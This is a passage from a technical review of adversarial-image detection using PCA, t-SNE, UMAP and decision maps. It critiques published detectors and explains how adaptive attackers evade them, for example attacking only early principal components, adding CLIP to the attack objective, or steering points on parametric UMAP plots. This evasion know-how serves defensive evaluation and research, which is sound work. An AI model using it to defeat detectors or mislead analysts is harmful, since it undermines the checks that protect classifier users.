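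They traced the effect to the border pixels of MNIST images, most of which are black in nearly every image because the digits sit in the middle of the frame. The late components consist almost entirely of these pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An ordinary attack makes some border pixels slightly brighter than black, which shows up in the late coordinates.

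For example, suppose images have three pixels. In benign images, the first two tend to brighten and darken together, and the third is always black. The first component is then roughly the sum of the first two pixels, the second is roughly their difference, and the third is the black pixel, with a variance of zero. The benign image (0.60, 0.50, 0) has a third coordinate of 0. If an attack changes it to (0.57, 0.53, 0.03), the third coordinate becomes 0.03, and a threshold of 0.01 catches it. But the threshold misses any attack that leaves the third pixel black, however much it changes the other two.

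Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between benign and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no black border. The difference on MNIST came from the way that dataset centres its digits.

Even on MNIST, an attacker can evade the detector by changing only the first k components, so that the image looks normal on the late ones. This would be difficult if attacks depended on the late components. Bhagoji and colleagues had assumed that they did, and built a defence in which the classifier receives only the first K coordinates. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers, with K between 9 and 784. The hardest to attack used 25 components and required changes nearly three times as large as the same network with all 784. But an undefended convolutional network was more accurate and even harder to attack, and putting the PCA step in front of a convolutional network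 added no robustness. An attacker can therefore change only the early components with little extra difficulty.

Li and Li applied PCA to internal features instead. Their detector has one stage for each convolutional layer, and each stage uses a linear boundary to separate the PCA coordinates of benign and adversarial images. An image must pass every stage to be accepted as benign. Against an early attack on ImageNet, the first stage caught 80% of adversarial images without a false alarm.

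Carlini and Wagner retrained the detector on images from their own attack and tested it on other images from the same attack. The first stage caught 62% of adversarial images with a false alarm rate of 37% on MNIST, and 56% with a false alarm rate of 40% on CIFAR-10. False alarms accumulate when an image has to pass every stage. If five stages each flagged 37% of benign images independently, together they would flag 90%. The complete detector had false alarm rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, so it failed even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

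### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

PCA projects images using a fixed linear formula. t-SNE and UMAP, which are used for most published scatter plots of internal features, instead move points around the plot until images that were neighbours in the original space are also neighbours in the plot.

t-SNE, or t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, works in four steps.

1. For each image i, turn the distance d to every other image into a weight, exp(−d²/2σᵢ²), and divide the weights by their sum. The algorithm chooses the width σᵢ so that every image has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets through a parameter called perplexity.
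2. For each pair, add the weight from i to j and the weight from j to i, and divide by twice the number of images. This gives the pair's target weight pᵢⱼ.
3. Place all the images on the plane, turn each distance d on the map into 1/(1 + d²), and divide by the sum over all pairs. This gives the pair's current weight qᵢⱼ.
4. Move the points by gradient descent to reduce the sum of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), which is large when close neighbours are far apart on the map.

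Suppose image A is 1 unit from B and 3 units from C, and σ is 1. The weights are 0.607 and 0.011, so B gets 98% of A's total and C gets 2%. If B is 1 unit from A on the map, C has to be about 10.4 units away to give the same ratio of weights. The map keeps B closer to A than C is, but does not keep the ratio of their distances.

UMAP, or uniform manifold approximation and projection, works similarly but computes the weights differently. It subtracts the distance to an image's nearest neighbour from each of that image's distances, so every image has at least one strong link. It combines the two one-way weights a and b of a pair into a + b − ab, so 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.9. It doesn't divide the weights on the map by a sum over all pairs, so it can work on a few pairs at a time, pulling linked images together and pushing randomly chosen ones apart.

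A detector has to place new images on an existing map. PCA does this with one dot product per coordinate. t-SNE and UMAP produce positions only for the images they started with, and each position depends on all the others. One solution is to rerun the method with the new image included, but this can move every other point. UMAP software can instead hold the old points still and optimise only the position of the new one. Parametric UMAP trains a neural network to produce the map and then applies the network to new images.

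### Projected features of attacked images

*Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* shows how much this choice matters. The classifier was an 18-layer network with 92.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its last layer before the output gives 512 numbers per image, which the researchers projected to two dimensions. They attacked the 9,276 test images that the network labelled correctly, using FGSM and BIM at 3/255 and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They left the Carlini-Wagner images unrounded because rounding them to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file undid most of the attacks.

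Each map's score is the share of attacked images whose nearest benign point on the map has the class that the classifier gave the attacked image. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

| Method | Images used to make the map | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | benign and attacked | 0.86 | 0.995 | 0.35 |
| t-SNE | benign and attacked | 0.86 | 0.995 | 0.21 |
| PCA | benign and attacked | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
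| Parametric UMAP | benign only | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| PCA | benign only | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| UMAP | benign only | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

UMAP scored highest when it mapped all the images together and lowest when it added the attacked images to a finished map. In the second case, its scores were close to the 0.10 expected from guessing among ten classes. A defender has to add images to a finished map, because the attacked images arrive later. Parametric UMAP's scores fell much less in this case.

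A high score means that an attacked image lands among benign images of the class the classifier wrongly gives it, where it is hard to pick out. Many attacked cars, for example, were spread evenly through the cluster of trucks. Position within a cluster was still somewhat informative. On the parametric map, aeroplanes that FGSM had turned into "ships" gathered on the left of the ship cluster, and those from BIM gathered on the right. A rule drawn around one of these groups would miss the other. The researchers did not propose a detector, and none of their attacks was designed to control where an image landed.

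### Decision trees on UMAP coordinates

In *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection Filtering and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Koroma, Narteni and colleagues (2025) built a detector by applying UMAP to pixels and giving the coordinates to a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of thresholds. For MNIST, they used 10,000 benign images and 10,000 from the Carlini-Wagner attack. With two UMAP dimensions, the tree wrongly flagged 85% of benign images as adversarial and was right 56% of the time overall. The false alarm rate fell to 50% with three dimensions and 20% with five. With ten, a single threshold of 5.113 on the last coordinate separated the two groups without error.

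This result is probably weak evidence about the attack. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers embedded the benign and adversarial images separately and then joined the coordinates. The orientation and position of a UMAP map can change from one run to the next. Koroma and colleagues noticed that the cluster of ones moved from the left of the map to the right when they embedded 10,000 MNIST images instead of all 70,000. If the two groups came from separate runs, a threshold on one coordinate might only identify which run an image came from.

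The attack's low success rate adds to the doubt. It fooled the MNIST classifier on only 2.4% of images, so the classifier still correctly labeled nearly all the images that the tree flagged as attacks. A simple check would be to embed two sets of benign images separately and train a tree to tell them apart. If that tree also made no errors, the rule would have nothing to do with adversarial changes.

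Their comparison with PCA fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. With five dimensions on CIFAR-10, UMAP gave 1% false alarms and missed 2% of attacks, while PCA gave 16% false alarms and missed 87%. Two nearly identical sets of images have nearly the same principal components, so separate PCA runs would leave much smaller differences for a tree to detect.

None of the attacks on this detector tried to evade it. Its developers ran all the tests, which is also true of the four detectors from 2026 that follow.

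### Loss traces and nearest neighbours

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make small random changes to the network's weights and record how each input's loss responds. If the network processes two inputs similarly, their losses should rise and fall together. The method does not project pixels or internal features. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani wanted to avoid internal features because attackers can imitate normal ones.

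The version tested on adversarial images works as follows.

1. Change the weights 2,000 times in succession, staying close to the trained values. After each change, record the loss of every input against the label that the original network predicted. The first 250 values are discarded, which leaves a trace of 1,750 losses per input.
2. Compute the correlation between the traces of every two inputs, including a set of trusted benign images. The distance between two inputs is 1 minus this correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.1.
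3. Treat inputs with the same predicted class as infinitely far apart, so that a shared label alone does not make them neighbours.
4. Apply UMAP to these distances, and score each input by its average distance on the map to the ten nearest trusted images.

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.982 for PGD and 0.880 for FGSM. Keenan and colleagues mainly study backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input, and they describe the evidence on adversarial images as preliminary.

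The method needs all the test inputs at once. The researchers suggest that this helps because abnormal inputs can resemble one another and form their own clusters. An attacker who sends one image would not produce such a cluster. The researchers also have a version that judges inputs one at a time, but all the results for adversarial images come from the version with UMAP.

No attacker in these tests knew about the detector. An attacker who did could choose several sets of altered weights in advance and search for an image whose losses under all of them resemble those of a benign image. Carlini and Wagner beat the dropout detector in much the same way.

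### PCA on similarity to captions

In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) inspect the image with CLIP, a separate model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that the embeddings of a matching pair point in similar directions. The detector scores how similar an image is to each of ten captions, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels".

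To combine the ten similarities into one score, Krakover and colleagues compute them for 200 benign images, scale each similarity to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and find the first principal component. They apply PCA to these similarities rather than to the CLIP embeddings. A new image's position along the component is its detection score. The detector needs no access to the classifier and takes about 0.009 seconds per image.

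The table compares the AUROC of this detector with that of the loss-trace detector for two classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. The Square attack uses only the classifier's outputs, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

| Attack | Loss traces, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Captions, Wide ResNet | Captions, ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.880 | 0.996 | 0.938 |
| PGD | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.954 |
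| AutoAttack | 0.972 | 0.998 | 0.979 |
| Square | 0.888 | 0.936 | 0.982 |
| Carlini-Wagner | not tested | 0.780 | 0.628 |
| DeepFool | not tested | 0.776 | 0.635 |

The caption detector does much worse on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, the two attacks that search for the smallest change. Krakover and colleagues explain that CLIP is sensitive to added noise, and the changes made by FGSM and PGD resemble noise. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool concentrate their changes along the edges of objects, where the changes look less like noise.

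The wording of the captions also matters. "A noisy image" was useless against every attack, although it means almost the same as the first caption on the list. The researchers picked the ten captions by hand, according to how well they worked on validation images. The method is "zero-shot" in that it trains no detector on attacked images, but its captions were still tuned and may work less well on other data.

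All the attacks targeted the classifier alone. An attacker who knew about the detector could include CLIP in the attack, because the score is a smooth function of the pixels. The detector combines the ten similarities into one number, so the attacker has only one extra condition to meet. The orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues is well suited to this situation.

### Neighbourhood scores under adaptive attack

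In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested their detector against attackers who knew about it. The detector protects vision-language models, which process images and text together, including CLIP, ALBEF and TCL. ALBEF and TCL have an extra network that fuses the image and the text into one embedding.

GeoDetect measures where an input's embedding lies relative to a random batch of benign embeddings, without using a two-dimensional map. It can use several scores, two of which were tested against adaptive attacks.

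- The neighbour distance is the average distance to the ten nearest benign embeddings.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on how quickly the distances grow from one neighbour to the next. It takes the logarithm of each neighbour's distance divided by the farthest neighbour's distance, averages the results, and returns −1 divided by this average.

For example, an input with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 has an LID of 1.4, while an input with neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 has an LID of 7.1. The second input has no close neighbours and several at nearly the same distance, a pattern GeoDetect treats as suspicious. A logistic regression combines the LID values from several layers.

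Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also prove that an adversarial embedding is, on average, farther from a random benign embedding than the unaltered embedding is. The proof assumes that benign embeddings lie close to a curved surface and that adversarial ones lie more than three times as far from it as any benign one. The second assumption comes from modelling the attacker as moving the embedding as far as possible from the benign distribution, which an attacker who wants to evade the detector has no reason to do.

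In the adaptive tests, the attack subtracts 0.1 times the detector's score from its usual objective. The attacker knows the model and the detector but uses a different batch of benign images. The table shows the AUROC on two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and COCO, for attacks on the image embedding.

| Score | Model | Flickr30k, ordinary | Flickr30k, adaptive | COCO, ordinary | COCO, adaptive |
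|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Neighbour distance | CLIP, ViT | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Neighbour distance | ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Neighbour distance | TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| LID | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| LID | CLIP, ViT | 0.99 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| LID | ALBEF | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
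| LID | TCL | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The neighbour distance was no better than guessing on two of the four models with Flickr30k, so the paper's conclusion that GeoDetect remains robust is hard to accept for that measure. LID still worked well on COCO, but on Flickr30k its AUROC for one CLIP model fell to 0.32, which means it rated the adversarial image as less suspicious than the benign one in about two thirds of pairs.

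Even the better figures may be too high. Adding the evasion term to attacks on the fused embedding raised LID's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.90 for ALBEF on Flickr30k, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for TCL on COCO. An attacker can always leave the term out, so a proper adaptive attack should never be easier to detect than an ordinary one. The adaptive tests on these two models also used smaller batches and fewer neighbours, which may account for part of the change. The single fixed weight is another likely cause. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also ran an attack that alternates between fooling the model and evading the detector, and report that GeoDetect withstood it.

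The neighbour distance could fail even without an adaptive attacker. It is computed from the image embedding alone, and when an ordinary attack targeted the fused embedding, its AUROC on Flickr30k was 0.55 for ALBEF and 0.33 for TCL.

### Whether two clouds of points differ

A scatter plot of benign and adversarial images can show clearly that the two groups differ, yet be of little use for judging a single image. Suppose a projection gives each image one coordinate, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and a mean of 0 for benign images and 0.5 for adversarial ones. A detector averages the coordinates of a batch that is either all benign or all adversarial, and uses a threshold that gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

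| Images in the batch | Threshold for the average | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.16 | over 99.9% |

The two distributions are the same in every row. Averaging cancels much of the variation between images, so a small shift becomes obvious in a large batch.

Statisticians call this comparison of groups a two-sample test. In 2017, Grosse and colleagues proposed one for adversarial images, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD adds the average similarities within the two groups and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. When Carlini and Wagner tried the test on images from their attack, they found no significant difference with sets of 100 MNIST images, or even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

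*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies such tests to the classifier's internal features. The defender keeps a set of benign images and compares each new batch of inputs with it. To set the threshold, a permutation test mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times, and computes the statistic for each split. The test flags the batch if the statistic for the original two sets is larger than 95% of these values. When the batch comes from the same distribution as the benign set, this happens at most 5% of the time.

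With MMD on internal features, the test detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD mostly responds to a shift in the average, while attacks also change how widely the features spread, so they use two other statistics. The first compares the spread of the benign images with that of the new batch, where spread is 1 minus the average similarity between different members of a group. If the average similarity is 0.7 among benign images and 0.5 in the new batch, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5. The second compares how the features vary when the researchers add random noise to the images.

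Together, the two statistics detected nearly every batch of ten images attacked at 4/255. Zhou and colleagues also tested batches in which as few as 20% of the images were adversarial, and report that the method remained robust against an attack designed to evade it.

A flagged batch does not show which of its images are adversarial, or whether any are. The test detects a difference between distributions, and Zhou and colleagues warn that harmless changes can also trigger it. A new camera or a change in the weather might do so. They propose using the test for monitoring, with an alarm that switches on other defences or calls in a person.

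### Whether one alarm is true

The chance that a flagged input is adversarial depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and one input in 1,000 is adversarial. Among 100,000 inputs, the counts are as follows.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

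Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are true. If half the inputs were adversarial, as in the test sets of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues and Koroma and colleagues, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be true. For half the alarms to be true at one attack per 1,000 inputs, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a low false alarm rate. On ImageNet with one CLIP model, GeoDetect's neighbour distance has an AUROC of 0.997, and its false alarm rate is 1.62% when it detects 95% of attacks. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 5.5% of its alarms would be true. LID on TCL with Flickr30k has an AUROC of 0.91 and a false alarm rate of 40.9%, so only 0.2% of its alarms would be true. Both results are for attackers who did not try to evade the detector.

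On CIFAR-10, the neighbour distance had a false alarm rate of 0.00% on about 2,000 benign images. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, which would mean 150 false alarms for every 95 true ones.

Testing batches of ten doesn't remove the problem. If attacks are independent and make up one input in 1,000, about 1% of batches contain an attack, nearly always just one among nine benign images. Even if the test caught all of these batches, with a false alarm rate of 5% only about 17% of flagged batches would contain an attack.

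## What two-dimensional maps distort and how they can be manipulated

A scatter plot of projected images leaves the space between the points blank. A decision map fills that space with the classifier's predictions, dividing it into regions whose borders are the decision boundaries. Researchers make a decision map in four steps.

1. Project a set of images to the plane, for example with t-SNE or UMAP.
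2. Learn an inverse, which takes a point on the plane and returns an image. The inverse is often a small neural network that learns to turn each projected point back into the image it came from.
3. Lay a fine grid over the plane, build an image at every grid point with the inverse, and run the classifier on it.
4. Colour each grid point by the predicted class, often with brightness for the classifier's confidence.

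Each grid point in a decision map represents an image generated by the inverse projection, so errors in both the projection and its inverse affect the map. The grid points in a cross-section instead represent exact, known changes to one image.

### A distance that includes the classifier

A projection of pixels may preserve differences that hardly matter to the classifier, such as brightness. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, therefore gave UMAP a different distance to work with. To compare two images x and y, they divide the straight line between them into equal steps p₀, p₁, …, pₙ and add up

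d(x, y) ≈ Σ [ (1 − λ) · JS(f(pᵢ₋₁), f(pᵢ)) + λ · ‖pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ‖ ]

Here f gives the classifier's probabilities, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities. JS is 0 when the sets are equal and 0.83 when each gives probability 1 to a different class. The weight λ, set to 0.65, determines how much ordinary distance counts.

When two images have the same label but another class lies between them, adding up the steps counts the switches between classes that comparing only the endpoints would miss. Suppose two images of ships are 1 apart in ordinary distance. If the classifier is certain of "ship" all along the line between them, the summed distance is 0.65. If it switches abruptly to "car" and back, the two switches add 0.35 × 2 × 0.83, and the summed distance becomes 1.23.

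The inverse builds the image at a grid point by averaging learned reference images, giving the most weight to those whose points are nearby.

Schulz and colleagues drew a map of 300 CIFAR-10 test images for a network with 91.7% accuracy. To check the map, they predicted the classifier's label for each image from its five nearest neighbours on the map. The predictions were correct for 96.3% of images, compared with 18.3% on a UMAP map that used ordinary distance. The comparison favours their method, because its distance already includes the classifier's outputs. They also rebuilt an image from each point and checked whether the classifier gave it the same label as the original. The labels agreed for 99.5% of the images used to fit the inverse mapping from points to images, and for 83.3% of the others. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the figures were 98.6% and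 95.0%.

They also added one adversarial image to the 300, a ship that the classifier labelled "car" after a single gradient-sign step. On the map, it lay in a small patch of "car" surrounded by "ship". Images rebuilt at several points across the patch all looked like similar ships, but their labels changed from "ship" to "car" and back. Schulz and colleagues call such a patch a pocket.

A pocket is weak evidence of an attack. The network mislabels about 8% of ordinary test images, which would be about 25 of the 300, and any of these could also produce a pocket. The adversarial image was also among the images used to make the map, so a defender who draws the map before receiving the image may see no pocket.

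### What the colours leave out

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024), in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, looked for information that an ordinary decision map hides. Their main example was a map of MNIST, made with t-SNE and a neural network that inverts the projection. The classifier's confidence was high everywhere on the map except in narrow bands along the borders, so the interior of every class looked equally safe.

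They then ran DeepFool on the image rebuilt at each grid point to estimate its edit distance. Within a single class, this distance varied in complex ways, and some whole regions were close to a decision boundary in image space. A point's distance to the nearest border on the map was therefore a poor guide to how much its image would have to change to get a different label. With their faster version of DeepFool, a map of 300 by 300 points took less than a second.

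One reason for the mismatch is that the inverse projection stretches some parts of the plane more than others. Suppose it turns the map coordinates (a, b) into an image with the three pixel values (a, 10b, 0). A border 0.01 away on the map is then 0.01 away in image space if it lies in the a direction, but 0.1 away if it lies in the b direction. Machado and colleagues measure the stretching at each grid point by squaring the derivatives of every pixel value with respect to the two map coordinates, adding them, and taking the square root. Here that gives √(1² + 10²), or about 10. Where the number is high, small details such as the exact position of a border can be misleading.

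Another overlay shows how far each rebuilt image is from the nearest training image. It revealed areas where the classifier made high-confidence predictions for images quite unlike any it was trained on.

Machado and colleagues also tried the overlays on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds wrongly labelled images to the training data. On the plain map, some of the poisoned examples seemed to lie far from any border, but the DeepFool overlay showed that all of them were very close to one. This test favoured the map, because the attacker had made the poisoned examples by applying the inverse projection to points near the borders. An ordinary adversarial image isn't made this way, and the map may contain nothing like it.

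### A surface in a space of thousands of dimensions

The inverse projection returns one image for each point on the plane, so all the images it can produce form a two-dimensional surface in a space that has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found this limitation in every existing inverse projection. The decision map shows how the classifier divides that surface, but an adversarial image can lie just off the surface.

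Suppose images have three pixels and the classifier's score is x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃, where a positive score means "deer" and a negative one "truck". The map's coordinates are the first two pixels, and its inverse produces only images whose third pixel is 0. A benign image (0.60, 0.50, 0) scores 0.10, so the classifier labels it "deer". An attacker changes the third pixel to 0.06, which lowers the score to −0.02 and changes the label to "truck".

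To place a new image on a finished map, Machado and colleagues search for the point whose rebuilt image is closest to it. This puts the altered image at (0.60, 0.50), the same point as the benign image, and the map colours that point "deer". The map also makes the benign image look safer than it is. It shows the border 0.07 away, but a change of 0.04 is enough to cross it when the third pixel can also change.

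Wang and colleagues built an inverse projection whose surface the user can move. A second network learns 16 numbers that describe what the projection loses about each image. The user picks a point on the map and a target image, then uses a slider to move the 16 numbers at that point towards the target's. Nearby points follow, so the surface bends towards the target without tearing. They mainly use it to edit pictures, for example to make a frowning dog smile. A defender could use the same controls to explore the space around a suspicious image, but would have to know which image to pull the surface towards.

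### Comparing an image's label with the map

In the three-pixel example, the altered image has the predicted label "truck" but lies in the "deer" part of the map. A detector could therefore flag an image when its predicted label differs from the class shown by the map's colour at its position. Measurements of map quality show how many false alarms this rule would cause.

*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) measures how often the map's colour at an image's position matches the classifier's label for that image. It compares ordinary maps with a new kind based on Shapley values. A pixel's Shapley value is its average contribution to the classifier's output over many subsets of the other pixels. Two pictures of the digit 2 in different colours can have very different pixel values but similar Shapley values if the classifier relies on the same parts of both. ShapDBM applies t-SNE to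 the Shapley values, but its inverse projection turns points on the map into ordinary images, because the classifier takes images as input.

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-4 contains four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Map accuracy, pixels | Map accuracy, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
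| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The rule's false alarm rate on these images is 100% minus the map accuracy. It would be 3.2% on the better MNIST map, 14.6% on the better SVHN map and 50.6% on the better CIFAR-4 map. On the full CIFAR-10, map accuracy was below 20% in early experiments, so more than 80% of benign images would cause a false alarm. DeepView does better there, but judging by its second check, about 17% of benign images that were not used to fit the inverse would still cause a false alarm.

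The ordinary SVHN map consisted of many small fragments, which could make a good classifier look erratic. The Shapley map had larger zones and showed that the classifier treated light digits on a dark background and dark digits on a light one as separate groups, mainly for the digits 3 and 7. This led Watkin and colleagues to apply an edge filter to those two classes, and accuracy rose by 1.3%.

On CIFAR-4, the rebuilt images did not resemble the originals under either method. Watkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for the Shapley map, which is meant to show how the classifier behaves rather than to reproduce the data. That is reasonable for exploring a classifier, but it is a problem for someone judging a particular photograph of an aeroplane, because the colour at the photograph's position shows the classifier's output for a different picture, which may have no visible aeroplane.

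### Clusters and outliers in t-SNE

Decision maps inherit the distortions of the projection they start from. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves several results about what a t-SNE plot can and cannot show.

They first show that a t-SNE plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. This can happen because adding the same constant to every squared distance in the dataset doesn't change t-SNE's result. The constant multiplies all of an image's weights by the same factor, which cancels when t-SNE divides the weights by their sum.

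In the earlier t-SNE example, image A was 1 unit from B and 3 units from C, so B received 98% of A's weight. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes them from 1 and 9 to 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. C was three times as far from A as B was and is now only 4% farther, but B still receives 98% of the weight and the plot is the same.

Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares a, a point's average distance to its own cluster, with b, its average distance to the nearest other cluster. When b is larger, the score is (b − a)/b, so it is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for clusters that barely differ. With a = 1 and b = 3, the score is 0.67 before the shift and 0.04 after it. The order of the distances doesn't change, so the plot can still show correctly which images are nearest to one another, but it cannot show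 how much nearer they are.

Another theorem is that any two plots t-SNE can produce from a given number of points can come from two datasets whose squared distances between points differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and got strikingly different plots from changes of at most 1%. The result matters in practice because distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, but it does not imply that an ordinary adversarial change would rearrange a plot.

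Adding a single point can also destroy the clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the clusters clearly. They then added one point at the average of all the others. It became the nearest neighbour of most of them and took much of the weight t-SNE gives to their neighbours, so the plot no longer showed the two clusters. PCA still showed both. UMAP reacted less to one such point, but several could noticeably change the shape of its clusters.

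The most important theorem for finding adversarial images limits how extreme an outlier can look in a t-SNE plot. To measure how extreme an outlier is, Bergam and colleagues take the width of the widest empty gap between one point and all the others, and divide it by the diameter of the others or by 1, whichever is larger. If the others have a diameter of 2 and the gap is 200, the result is 100. They prove that for a large dataset, this value cannot exceed about 3.27 in a finished t-SNE plot, however extreme the outlier was in the data. t-SNE guarantees each point a minimum share of the total weight, so it pulls even a very distant point towards the rest.

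In practice the value seldom exceeded 0.2. One test plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom had committed fraud. All 50 were outliers in the original data. PCA kept most of them apart from the honest users, but t-SNE mixed the two groups together.

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, seem to disagree. They reviewed 136 papers that used projections and rated both methods as suitable for finding outliers and clusters, but not for comparing distances or densities. Their ratings combine results from earlier benchmarks and user studies, which often involved judging whether a point belongs to a cluster. Under the theorem, t-SNE can still show moderate outliers, so the two positions are compatible in principle. However, the fraud data show that t-SNE can hide the outliers a user cares about.

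An adversarial image may not be an outlier. Its pixels differ only slightly from those of the original, so a faithful map of pixels would put it next to the original. On a map of internal features, it may land among images of the wrong class. A t-SNE plot with no isolated points is therefore no evidence that the images are benign.

### Chance in UMAP plots

UMAP randomly selects which pairs of points to push apart, and often uses randomness to find neighbours. *UMAP* (2018), which introduced the method, reported that UMAP plots were significantly more stable than t-SNE plots. That comparison measured how much a plot changed when it was made from a sample of one biological dataset.

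*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) examines how UMAP plots of the same data differ between runs. It describes up to 1,000 runs on each of 31 datasets, all with UMAP's default settings. The researchers aligned pairs of plots as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference, called the Procrustes distance, which varied greatly between datasets. For one dataset of three-dimensional circles, even the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run.

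*GhostUMAP2* (Jung, Fujiwara and Jo, 2025) tests whether UMAP gives individual points stable positions. The method makes copies of a point, called ghosts, and starts them at slightly different positions within a circle of radius r. The real points pull and push the ghosts, but the ghosts don't affect the real points. A point counts as stable if all its ghosts end up within a circle of radius d. Jung and colleagues observed that UMAP often placed points mostly by chance rather than according to their neighbours, so an image that sits alone in one plot may lie inside a cluster in the next.

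Stable plots can be wrong too. In the study with the 1,000 runs, UMAP was also applied to points from a three-dimensional normal distribution, which has a single smooth peak. The plots showed patches of higher and lower density that were not part of the distribution. These patches were almost identical in every run because UMAP was reproducing the random noise in that sample. Repeating the plot to check it would therefore have given an analyst false confidence.

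*ibUMAP* (2026) presents a version of UMAP that preserved more of each point's 15 nearest neighbours from run to run than the standard software did on 58 of 66 datasets. According to the paper, such agreement between runs does not mean the plot is faithful to the original data.

### Moving a point on the plot

An attacker can also make a plot misleading. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Aided Visualizations*, Fujiwara, Kucher and colleagues (2024) attacked parametric UMAP, the version of UMAP in which a neural network produces the coordinates. They used chemical measurements of 178 wines from three grape varieties, with 13 values per wine, rather than images.

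In the simplest attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the resulting plot. The attacker changes each of the 13 values slightly, one at a time, to see which change moves the point most. This takes 14 inputs, including the original. The attacker then makes a large change to the most influential value, which was the amount of flavanoids, a group of plant compounds.

Fujiwara and colleagues altered the normalised flavanoid value of a wine of the third variety. Adding 5 moved its point to the second variety's cluster, and adding 10 moved it near the first variety's. The altered value was far outside the normal range, but the point didn't look like an outlier, so an analyst who saw only the plot would take it for an ordinary wine of another variety.

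A stronger attacker can choose where the point lands. The attacker collects inputs and their positions, trains a substitute network to imitate the projection, and uses its gradients to find an input that lands at the desired position. Fujiwara and colleagues aimed for (−2.5, −2.5), and changing two of the input's 13 values was enough for the real projection to place it close by. They suspect this worked because networks of this kind are close to linear, so a steady change in one value moves the point steadily across the plot.

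With many altered inputs, they replaced the second variety's cluster with false points. An analyst would then conclude that this variety contains more flavanoids than the first, when its real values mostly lie between those of the other two. They also placed one point so far away that the software rescaled the axes and squeezed all the real clusters into a small area, where further manipulation would be hard to see.

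These attacks did not have to keep their changes small. An attacker who alters an image cannot raise a pixel far above white, but can change thousands of pixels slightly. The wine results therefore show that a learned projection is easy to manipulate, but they do not show how large a change an image would need.

### Moving the point and fooling the classifier

Changing an image's label and moving its point on the map are separate goals for an attacker. If an analyst can compare the label with the point's position, an attacker who achieves only one of these goals leaves a visible mismatch.

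| | Point stays with the true class | Point moves to another class |
|---|---|---|
| Label stays correct | nothing unusual | correct label in the wrong cluster |
| Label becomes wrong | wrong label in the true cluster | nothing unusual, if the label matches the new cluster |

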